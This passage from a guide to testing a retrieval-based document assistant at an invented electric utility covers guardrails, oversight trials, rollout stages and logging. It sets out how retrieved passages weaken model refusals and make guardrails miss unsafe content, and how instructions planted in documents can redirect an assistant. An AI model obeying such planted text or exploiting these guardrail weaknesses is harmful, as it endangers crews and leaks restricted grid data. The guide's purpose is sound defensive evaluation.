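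For class 3, the invented utility could add a fixed rule that doesn't depend on wording. Experts would mark every section that contains switching steps, protection settings or safety instructions, and the assistant would show only a link whenever the search returned a marked section. This rule fails when a mark is missing, while the judge fails on unusual phrasing, so fewer requests should get past both. However, someone who wants a part number may get only a link because the search also returned a marked section.

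To measure the overlap, the team runs the same 200 class 3 cases through each filter separately and records which cases each one misses. If each filter misses 20 cases and 11 of them are the same, the joint miss rate is 5.5%. The team should run the same test on legitimate questions, because a second filter can block more of them. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% can together block up to 4%, or 20 questions a day.

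The team also has to decide how to count referrals to a person. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A referral should count as caught only if someone is on duty to deal with it, including at night.

### How retrieved text changes models and filters

Many developers test a model's refusals and a filter's verdicts on short questions, without any documents. Adding retrieved passages can change both.

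In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight behaved markedly differently with the passages, mostly for the worse. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful passages explain only a small part of this rise. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and the rate with those sets was still 7.9%. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a text on how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Sometimes it added knowledge from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, with 0.3% unsafe answers without passages and 0.7% with harmless ones.

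The follow-up by Indira Saravanan and Fraser partly qualifies this finding. They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions and controlled which documents each model received. When one document contained the answer, all five gave more harmful responses. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, three models' harmful responses returned to about their normal level or below, one model was slightly worse, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. Random documents made every model safer, so the length of the added text alone wasn't the cause. Harmless passages seem to weaken refusals in some models but not others, so the utility has to test the model it uses.

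Most of these questions concerned crimes, weapons or self-harm, which few technicians will ask about. But a utility's model may obey an instruction such as "never write switching steps" when tested without retrieved passages, and break it when the prompt contains the steps. Every test of such an instruction should therefore include retrieved passages that contain the forbidden content.

Retrieved text can also change a guardrail's verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on the same harmful questions with and without harmless retrieved text. The text changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions and 8.4% of those on answers. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% went from right to wrong. Adding just one document produced most of the effect. On innocent questions, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but two-thirds of those changes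 were corrections. This suggests that harmless text pushes guardrails towards "safe" whatever the question. Telling the guardrail to ignore the documents helped only a little, as did letting one model reason for longer.

Guardrails also miss more unsafe content in long texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on short unsafe texts hidden in harmless ones of up to about 32,000 words. The share of unsafe texts detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text, detection fell by only 18 points, so the main cause was dilution by harmless text. Checking the text in smaller pieces recovered part of the loss.

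These results suggest that the invented utility's question filter should receive only the question, and that any filter on passage content should check passages one at a time. But more checks produce more false blocks. If a filter wrongly removes 2% of good passages, nearly 10% of questions will lose at least one of their five passages. The team should repeat its retrieval tests with the passage filter switched on.

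A guardrail may also return no usable verdict. On the longest texts, four of the LongGuard configurations returned none in 6.5 to 40% of cases. In She and colleagues' tests, one model reached its output limit while reasoning and gave no verdict about 20% of the time. The utility should decide in advance what the assistant does when there is no verdict, and test that response by switching the guardrail off. The invented assistant should show only links until the guardrail works again.

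### Documents that carry instructions

A language model receives the user's question, the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. It has no completely reliable way of distinguishing instructions from information. A sentence in a document can therefore change how the model behaves, whether someone wrote it to manipulate the model or as an innocent note to a human reader.

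A filter can look for instructions planted in documents, but it will miss some. Yang notes that determined attackers have got past many published filters, and a test on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how a filter will perform against someone who keeps trying. Limits on what the assistant can access or do are more dependable, because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. For example, an assistant whose account has no permission to change maintenance records can't change one, even if it tries to follow an instruction planted in a manual.

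The invented assistant is already read-only. Its search should also run with the access rights of the person asking, so that a misleading instruction can't make it reveal a network diagram to someone who isn't allowed to open it. With these limits, the worst result is a wrong or missing answer. That can still be dangerous, so the checks on documents and answers remain necessary.

Access limits are also easier to test than filters. The team logs in with the assistant's account and tries to edit a record, open a restricted file and send a message outside the company. The document system and the network should block every attempt, even with the guardrails switched off. If any attempt succeeds, the utility should remove that permission before spending more time on filters.

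If the utility later lets the assistant prepare switching requests, it should add only permission to save a draft and leave approval to the control room. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends setting permissions for each task and checking that operators can revoke restricted operations. The team can test this by withdrawing the new permission while the assistant is preparing a request and confirming that it can no longer save the draft.

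## Testing whether people catch the assistant's errors

Some wrong answers will get past every filter, and the utility then relies on its staff to notice them. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, asks nuclear regulators whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. When the invented utility set its limits, it guessed that reviewers might catch 19 errors out of 20 or only four out of five. It doesn't yet know which rate is closer to its own staff's.

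### Four oversight arrangements

A utility can have the user check every answer before acting, add a second person for some classes, have experts sample answers afterwards, or let staff refer doubtful answers to an engineer. Each arrangement needs different people and a different amount of time:

| Arrangement (invented example) | Time per day | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
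| User checks before acting | 480 answers × 2 minutes = 16 hours across all staff | Cited section, its revision and any notices in force | Able to do the job without the assistant | Reject the answer and use the ordinary search |
| Second person checks class 2 | 80 answers × 10 minutes = 13 hours | The question and the documents, but not the assistant's answer | As experienced as the first planner | Hold the work order |
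| Expert samples afterwards | 25 answers × 10 minutes = 4 hours | Logged question, passages, answer and what the user did | Knows the equipment and the marking rules | Recall a work order, suspend a use |
| Engineer decides doubtful cases | 10 cases × 15 minutes = 2.5 hours | The answer, the reason for doubt and conditions on site | Knows how the equipment was designed | Settle the value, stop the job |

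The first arrangement uses up some of the time the assistant saves and gives the check to the person who most wants to get on with the job. Sampling takes little work, but an expert who reads 25 of 500 answers will see about one of the day's 20 wrong ones, probably after someone has used it. Sampling is mainly useful for showing managers how well the other checks are working.

Referring answers to an engineer works only if someone doubts them. People will refer a garbled answer, but they probably won't refer a fluent one that gives last year's inspection interval.

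Adding a second person may not catch more errors. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that the other has checked. The second planner at the invented utility therefore looks up the answer before seeing the assistant's version, then compares the two.

### What Article 14 and the OT guidance require

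Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Most of what the invented assistant does probably falls outside that class, but the article is still a useful checklist. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
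- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The provider has to make this possible, partly through the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support could reasonably include time, although the article doesn't mention it. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

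Neither article specifies how many errors the overseers should catch. An operator could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and still not know whether they notice one in ten wrong answers or nine in ten.

In their joint OT guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to put the recommendations of passive AI systems through their existing change management process. At the invented utility, a work order based on the assistant's answer would need the same approval as any other. The agencies also advise training staff to check AI output against independent evidence, such as voltage readings, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. The technician at capacitor bank 3 would therefore need to test for voltage before earthing, whatever the screen shows.

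The agencies expect human oversight to detect errors and keep staff in practice, but they give no figures for how often it succeeds. They also want operators to know how often the AI system raises false alarms or misses real problems. An operator needs a separate test to measure how often its staff catch the system's errors.

### How often people accept wrong advice

There is little evidence from control rooms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, tested alarm displays and procedures as support tools for operators of a process plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used statistical models to find which operator behaviours predict a correct response to an alarm. Neither study measured how often people catch a language model's mistakes, and the better measurements of this come from medicine.

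*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the closest model for a utility, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

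Physicians who received only correct advice chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with planted errors. These averages include three cases where both groups received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the errors lowered accuracy there by almost 30 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically, but this was not enough to protect them from the errors.

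Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced people miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

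Results from ordinary practice can look better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's text, but nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

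These findings apply only partly to a utility. Planners may catch more errors than clinicians, because a diagnosis is a judgement, whereas a planner can often settle a question by opening the right page. But the trial in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases, while the invented assistant is wrong about 4% of the time, and people who rarely see an error have less reason to keep looking. Stein calls this learned carelessness and warns that the worst failures of a 95% accurate tool may come after its users have stopped checking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases rather than live consultations. Their results should therefore apply better to a planner at a desk than to a control room during a storm.

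### Explanations, citations and warnings

If people accept wrong answers because they can't see how the model arrived at them, an explanation should help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases. GPT-4 gave one group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, and a third its step-by-step reasoning. A fourth group worked without AI. The study left the model's own mistakes in place.

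| Format | Model's first diagnosis correct | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list with reasons | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did best overall, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

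The table gives only weak support for that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may have arisen because the model was right more often in that format. A regression that controlled for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The result for ranked lists is clearer and more worrying, because a list of alternatives seems likely to encourage people to think.

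Stein reports a similarly disappointing result from a large study of clinicians. Deliberately biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these experiments tested a link to a controlled document, which is the main way the invented assistant helps people check its answers. A link should work better than an explanation because it leads to evidence that the model didn't write. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. The link should therefore open the exact section and show the revision number, rather than open page 1 of a 300-page manual. But a link to a withdrawn revision would seem to confirm an outdated interval.

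Warnings have shown some benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

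A utility could build such a signal from the judge it already uses to grade answers. It would need to test what happens when the signal is wrong, because language models often make the same mistakes, and marking a false answer as correct could be worse than showing no signal.

### When the pair does worse than one alone

A person and an assistant together can perform worse than the assistant alone, although managers often assume the pair will do at least as well as the better of the two. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed cases, some using a language model and others using only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

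People can also do worse with an assistant than without one. In the study of biased advice that Stein describes, clinicians would have been more accurate without the AI. In other studies that Stein reviews, 6 to 11% of consultations with an automated aid ended with a clinician changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study made too little use of good advice, whereas the clinicians given biased advice trusted it too much. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would help the second group but might lead the first to use good advice even less. A trial therefore has to include correct answers as well as wrong ones.

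### A seeded-error trial

In a seeded-error trial, people do realistic tasks with an assistant that gives some answers the organisers know are wrong. The invented utility recruits 12 operators, a mix of maintenance planners and control-room staff who plan maintenance. Each works through 50 class 2 scenarios with the assistant, whose answers are correct in 40 and wrong in 10.

For the trial, the team picks ten of the 14 wrong answers in class 2 from its earlier test, including an outdated interval, a value for the wrong substation and a missing warning. It uses real errors because invented ones could be easier to notice than those the assistant makes.

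The same operators also complete 50 comparable scenarios with the document system's ordinary search. Half the operators start with the search and half with the assistant, and each group uses the assistant on the set of scenarios that the other group completes with the search. This prevents practice or an easier set from favouring one method.

The operators know that the assistant can be wrong, but not how often. As in the mammogram experiment, the first answers are all correct, because a mistake in the first five minutes would make the operators more alert. The test runs in a copy of the work order system, so no false instruction can reach a crew. Afterwards, the team shows each operator which answers were wrong.

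For each scenario, the team records whether the operator rejected the answer, whether the final work order was correct, how long it took and whether the operator opened the source. The final work order matters because an operator can reject a wrong interval and replace it with another wrong one. A short questionnaire after each session measures workload.

| Assistant's answer (invented results) | Rejected | Accepted | All |
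|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Right | 24 | 456 | 480 |

The operators caught 72 of the 120 errors, or 60%, and needlessly rejected 24 of the 480 correct answers, or 5%.

At 500 questions a day and the 4% error rate from the earlier test, the assistant gives about 20 wrong answers a day. If staff catch 60% of them, they miss 8, or 1.6% of all answers. Even after staff review, that is above the 1% limit for class 2, which strictly applies to answers before review.

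The result for class 2 alone is worse. The assistant's error rate there is almost 5%, so about 2% of its answers would be wrong and unnoticed. With 80 class 2 questions a day, that is around 580 errors a year. The utility took its 1% limit from the planners' own error rate with the old search, so a planner with the assistant would make about twice as many errors as a planner without it. To reach 1%, reviewers would have to catch:

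required detection rate = 1 − (acceptance limit ÷ error rate) = 1 − (1% ÷ 5%) = 80%

The 60% catch rate is less certain than it would be with 120 independent results, because each operator contributed ten. If results from the same operator are as correlated as the utility assumed for questions from the same procedure (ρ = 0.3), the 120 results are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval is then 43 to 77%, which is entirely below 80%. Operators would probably catch a smaller share of errors in real use, because errors would be rarer. A fifth of the answers in the trial were wrong, whereas at an error rate of 4%, each operator would have to work through 250 answers to meet ten errors.

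The average catch rate may combine very different results for different errors. Suppose 11 of the 12 operators catch the value for the wrong substation, but only two catch the outdated interval, because the linked document shows the same interval. More training won't solve the second problem, so the utility has to fix the index.

Records of whether planners opened the source can also help explain why they missed errors. Suppose they opened it for 80 of 120 wrong answers and caught 66 of those, but caught only 6 of the other 40. The statement of use requires planners to open the source every time, so they would have skipped a required step for a third of the wrong answers. The interface could require them to open the source before it releases a work order. The gain might be smaller than these figures suggest, since some planners may have opened the source because the answer already looked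 odd.

**Suspicion and skill.** A higher detection rate doesn't always mean that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may just reject more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes it for language models in nuclear work. One of its measures is:

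d′ = z(detection rate) − z(needless rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. For the invented operators, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. If the utility adds a red warning banner and a second trial finds 75% detection and 11% needless rejection, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.23), again about 1.9. The banner has made people more suspicious but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. At 480 correct answers a day, needless rejections would rise from 24 to about 53. That might still be worthwhile in class 2, where a missed error can damage equipment, but not for drafting emails.

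Suppose a second planner also reviews each answer, and each planner misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. At a 5% error rate, 0.8% of answers would then be wrong and unnoticed, which meets the limit. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 28% of errors get past both, and 1.4% of answers are wrong and unnoticed. The second review is therefore worth 13 hours a day only if the two planners' misses are nearly independent. The utility should measure the correlation in the same trial by having pairs of operators review the same answers.

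### What nuclear validation adds

The trial shows whether people reject wrong answers at a desk, but not whether they do the job safely when using the assistant, their procedures and their equipment together. Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review how well applicants have designed control rooms for the people in them. One of its main tests is integrated system validation. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method and review criteria for this test.

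In such a validation, representative crews run through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents on a realistic simulator, with the actual procedures and displays. The organisers decide in advance which results mean pass or fail. They also measure workload and awareness of the plant's condition, among other things, to help explain a failure. Participants shouldn't come from the design team, since people who built a system know how to avoid its weaknesses.

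*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models. Its framework includes tests of whether users can do real tasks with the deployed system, and studies that compare versions with people involved. The framework helps an operator choose which kinds of test to run but doesn't specify methods or measures. The paper also recommends matching the effort to the risk, so a utility needn't build a full simulator to test an assistant that looks up part numbers.

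For the invented utility, the most useful idea is to run each scenario until the work is finished. In the capacitor bank 3 example, the assistant's link bypassed a temporary notice about a damaged resistor. Grading the answer could not have caught this, because the link was correct and led to the current procedure. A crew doing the job in a training yard, with a harmless dummy in place of the bank, would have exposed the problem when it reached for the earthing stick after ten minutes.

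The team should also test with the phones, guardrails and interruptions that staff will have, and include night-shift crews as well as volunteers who like new software. It could require crews to complete every scenario without an unsafe action, and use time and workload to diagnose problems. A handful of crews can reveal a serious flaw in how people and equipment work together, but, like 12 operators, they are too few to establish a low error rate.

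### Keeping the ability to check

People can check an assistant only if they still know how to do the work without it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Stein expects the same in document review, where a team may maintain its output while losing the ability to find errors independently.

Long-term evidence on language models is still weak. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites mainly opinion papers and surveys for the danger that trainees will stop reasoning for themselves. It also cites experiments in which structured help improved trainees' immediate results. Aviation research supports part of this concern more firmly. Stein reports that more automation can improve flying and reduce workload while pilots pay less attention to their main instruments.

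Stein also reports that training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them about possible failures, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. In one set of simulator studies, pilots who had said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false alert did so when one occurred. The invented utility could therefore use seeded errors for training too, and change the errors every few months so that staff don't memorise them.

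In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable accepted wrong advice less often and overlooked fewer problems that the system hadn't flagged. Following a procedure did not have the same effect. A named planner who has to write down which section supports the interval will probably check more carefully than one who ticks a box marked "reviewed".

To find out whether planners' skills are fading, the utility can switch the assistant off for one training session each quarter and have them answer questions with the ordinary search. The trial's comparison results provide the baseline. If planners who used to get 1% of class 2 questions wrong now get 3% wrong, the utility can no longer count on the ordinary search as its fallback.

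## Trying the assistant in the operator's own systems

A training session with the assistant switched off shows whether planners can still use the ordinary search, but not whether that search will be running during a storm. The earlier tests also used prepared questions on a lightly loaded system. The utility still has to try the assistant with its own networks, logins and outages, without exposing crews to undiscovered errors.

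### Five stages

CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on test infrastructure, where simple simulations let them try changes quickly. They recommend moving next to realistic systems outside production, some with real hardware attached, and testing in production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies don't define "sufficient", so operators have to set their own conditions for moving on.

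The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments. This makes a document assistant harder to test, because made-up manuals lack the bad scans and near-identical site names that cause many of its errors. The invented utility starts with public manuals and dummy network diagrams. In the second stage, it loads the real documents and protects the copy as strictly as the originals.

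| Stage (invented utility) | Entry condition | What the team measures | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test environment | Signed statement of use and a failure list | Planted faults, connections between components | A component drops labels or version numbers |
| 2. Realistic copy | Stage 1 faults fixed, version frozen | The 750 questions, delay, outages, access rights | A restricted passage reaches the wrong role, or the fallback fails |
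| 3. Silent running | Stage 2 tests passed, log working | Errors on real questions, delay by hour | Hidden text becomes visible to staff |
| 4. Limited pilot | Class limit met in stages 2 and 3, users trained | Errors, use of sources, time per task | Someone acts unsafely on an answer, or a class 3 question gets a written one |
| 5. Wider release | Pilot within limits, storm drill passed | Monthly expert sample, complaints, outages | Error rate above the class limit |

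In silent running, the assistant answers real questions but staff don't see the answers. The invented utility gives staff a new question box that returns only the ordinary search results. It can still include Class 2 in this stage, even though that class failed its earlier test, because a hidden answer can't mislead a planner.

Over 20 days the utility collects about 10,000 questions, of which 400 belong to class 3. If the two class 3 guardrails together miss 5.5% of them, as in the earlier example, the assistant writes 22 answers that it should have replaced with a link. The team can study all 22 without having put anyone at risk. The team also learns how often staff ask about tables, drawings and things the documents don't cover.

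Silent running gives a biased sample of queries, because people who get search results back will tend to type keywords and can't ask follow-up questions about answers they never saw. The experts who grade the hidden answers may also discover that a planner found the wrong revision with the ordinary search, so they need a quick way to warn that planner.

The pilot then shows class 1 answers to 20 planners for eight weeks. At 25 questions a day, they ask about 1,000 questions, and at the earlier error rate of 3.5%, they receive about 35 wrong answers. If they report only five, they most likely missed the rest, so experts should also grade a random sample. The team should check early whether people use the assistant enough. Sainju and colleagues report that the assistant at the Advanced Photon Source averaged eight queries a day over two months. At that rate, collecting 300 questions would take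 more than five weeks.

### Delay at peak load

In the Ontario Power Generation pilot, Mercier and colleagues measured a median response time of 8.3 seconds, most of it spent generating the text. One response in 20 took longer than 14.8 seconds. A planner at a desk could tolerate these delays, but response times can rise steeply when many people use the assistant at the same time.

Suppose the invented assistant handles one question at a time, each takes 8 seconds, and questions arrive at random. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before work on a question begins:

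busy share = questions per hour × 8 ÷ 3,600

average wait in seconds = busy share × 8 ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

| Questions per hour | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.5 seconds |
| 300 | 67% | 8 seconds |
| 400 | 89% | 32 seconds |
| 440 | 98% | 176 seconds |

At 450 questions an hour the queue grows without limit, but a test at 300 would show no problem. Real servers work on several questions at once and slow down less predictably, so the team has to measure the delay.

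The operator can replay the questions from the busiest hour of a past storm at normal, double and quadruple speed, with every guardrail switched on. The hypothetical utility requires 95% of responses to arrive within 20 seconds at double speed. If a response takes longer, the screen shows ordinary search results instead. The team also counts how many users received only a link because a guardrail timed out. Showing only links under heavy load is safe, but crews should know before a storm that this can happen.

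Longer tasks need a separate time limit and probably a separate queue. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Ontario Power Generation assistant, which searches regulatory filings, typically takes 10 to 20 minutes for complex research and sometimes up to an hour. In a shared queue, one such task could hold up a crew's simple look-up.

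### Outages, fallback and storms

Under the joint guidance, operators should expand their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The utility should try each bypass on the realistic copy, then repeat the important ones during the pilot.

| Test (invented utility) | How the team runs it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor service lost | Cut the connection while the base model is writing | No partial answer appears; ordinary search opens within 30 seconds |
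| Site network lost | Disconnect a substation and its phones | The crew finds the current procedure in its offline copy |
| Register unavailable | Switch off the register of current revisions | The assistant shows no procedure link that it can't confirm |
| Return to manual working | Switch off the assistant during a shift, without warning | Staff complete ten set tasks no slower or less accurately than before the assistant |
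| Storm | Combine peak load, a failed network link and new temporary notices | Nobody gets an answer that a notice has overridden |

A partial answer is dangerous because it may contain a rule without its exception. The vendor might also respond to an outage by switching to a different model or a data centre in another country. Ontario Power Generation can't send sensitive regulatory data to cloud services outside Canada, so when its main provider offered image analysis only from abroad, de Costa and colleagues used a less capable model hosted in Canada for that task. A backup service has to meet the same location rules and pass the same tests as the main one. Otherwise the assistant should shut down and leave staff with the ordinary search.

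The fallback also has to be independent of the assistant. If the assistant and the document system share a login server, a failure of that server disables both. The team can test for this by switching off each shared service in turn.

Dependence on the assistant grows with use, so a fallback that worked in the pilot may not work two years later. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's regulators cited "growing dependency" on AI as a risk when they began examining utilities' systems.

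During storms, the facts also change faster than the index. The invented utility updates its index every night, so if engineers lower a line's permitted load at noon, the assistant will give the old figure until the next morning. The team should post a temporary rating during the drill and ask the assistant about it five minutes later. Until the index can update within minutes, the assistant should check a live list of notices before it answers, or refuse questions about equipment ratings during a declared emergency.

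### The same question under different roles

To test access rights, the team logs in as a protection engineer, a planner, a field technician and an employee whose access the utility removed yesterday, and asks the same questions from each account, such as "How do the relays at substation 14 connect to the control room?" The team compares the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because a model may receive a restricted passage without using it. Document titles and refusals can also leak information, as when "You may not open the firewall diagram for substation 14" confirms that the diagram exists.

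Some systems store common answers to save time, and the engineer should first ask whether the assistant does this, because a stored answer could reach the next person without a new permission check. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) lists stored answers among the future plans for a chatbot at NIST. In an assistant with restricted documents, the store would have to keep a separate answer for each set of permissions.

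In North America, some of these documents fall under the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes for the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid. The standards protect information that someone could use to break into those systems or threaten their security. A single device name doesn't count, but a network layout or a collection of network addresses can. An assistant could assemble a protected list from individually harmless pieces, so the team should also test it by asking for "the network address of every relay at substation 14".

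Of the standards, CIP-011 and CIP-004 matter most here. CIP-011 requires the operator to identify protected information and keep it confidential. CIP-004 requires the operator to authorise access according to need, review it at least every 15 months, and remove it by the end of the day after someone leaves. These duties cover high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, and the operator should check the exact scope in the version now in force.

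The standards don't forbid cloud services. Under CIP-004, a person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so strong encryption can prevent a storage provider's staff from having access. But a base model can only process readable text, so the utility has to establish whether the vendor's employees could read the prompts or the vendor's own logs. It should also treat the index, the assistant's log and the experts' grading sheets as copies of protected information, and authorise the people who handle them.

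### Moving data out of OT in one direction

If the utility later wants the assistant to show equipment readings, the OT network should push them out, as the joint guidance recommends. The guidance also calls for one-way transfer and an audited staging area for data that must reach business networks.

In the strictest version, a program inside OT collects the readings and passes them to a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. A server on the far side checks the format, records what arrived and passes a copy to the business network. The assistant reads only that copy. An attacker who takes over the assistant has no route back through the diode. A firewall rule that lets OT start the connection is weaker, because ordinary network protocols still carry replies inward.

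With one-way hardware, the receiver can't confirm delivery or request a missing reading, so the sender should number its messages and the server should flag gaps. To test this setup, the team tries to send a message into OT from the business side, then stops the feed and checks that the assistant reports the age of its last reading. The team should also confirm that the extra traffic doesn't slow the systems that control equipment.

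### A log that can reconstruct an answer

Suppose a planner at the invented utility issues a work order in March with the wrong inspection interval, and an engineer investigates in June. Asking the assistant again won't establish what happened. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, and on models that vary from run to run. By June the utility may have changed several of these, so the log has to preserve what the planner received.

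| What to record | What the engineer can find out |
|---|---|
| Time, exact question, user's role and permissions | Whether the use was permitted |
| Document numbers and revisions | Whether the source was current that day |
| Full text and rank of the five passages | Whether they supported the answer |
| The other candidate passages | Whether the reranker dropped the right one |
| Versions of the model, prompt, index and settings | Whether the utility had tested that combination |
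| Guardrail decisions, scores and thresholds | Which filter should have stopped the answer |
| Draft text, final text and links opened | What the planner saw and checked |

Here "prompt" means everything the base model received, including the standing instructions. CISA and its partners also advise operators to give the AI system its own identity in the logs, so that nobody mistakes its actions for a person's.

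Storing the full text of the candidate passages takes little space. If each question produces 50 candidates of two kilobytes each, 500 questions a day take up about 50 megabytes, or 18 gigabytes a year. Storing only document numbers would save most of that space, but the engineer would then have to look up the passages in an index that has since changed.

Assistants that search repeatedly need a longer log. In the first version of Ontario Power Generation's regulatory assistant, the same query always retrieved the same text, which made faults easier to trace. In the latest version, a main agent gives parts of the task to helper agents, which return only a summary, so the log must also include the helpers' searches and the passages they retrieve.

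Many utilities may not have such records. One expert told Utility Dive that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system read and did, or why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgement, but it fits a separate warning in Utility Dive about AI tools that sort security alerts. If such a tool reduces 10,000 daily events to 500, the operator may have no record of why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. A document assistant would leave a similar gap if its log omitted rejected passages and blocked questions.

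The vendor may hold some of the evidence. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that organisations in the EU that must explain a decision often lack the technical records to do so. The contract should let the utility export its logs and keep them after the contract ends. The team can test the log by giving 20 old entries to an engineer who didn't work on the project. If the engineer can't identify the revision, passages and guardrail decisions behind each answer, the log isn't ready for the pilot.

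### NIST's internal chatbot

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built a small retrieval chatbot so that staff could search its cybersecurity guidance, and NIST has published an unusually frank account of it. Booth and colleagues ran the chatbot on a single machine with four graphics processors and restricted it to trusted users on the internal network. They ruled out commercial models because of privacy and cost. They first tried the largest Llama 3.1 model, but it was too slow on their hardware, so they settled for one about a sixth of its size.

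The chatbot retrieves three passages and cites the page each came from. A filter then uses the base model to check whether the passages support the answer, and withholds the answer if they don't. Since the same model writes and checks the answer, it may well repeat its own mistake.

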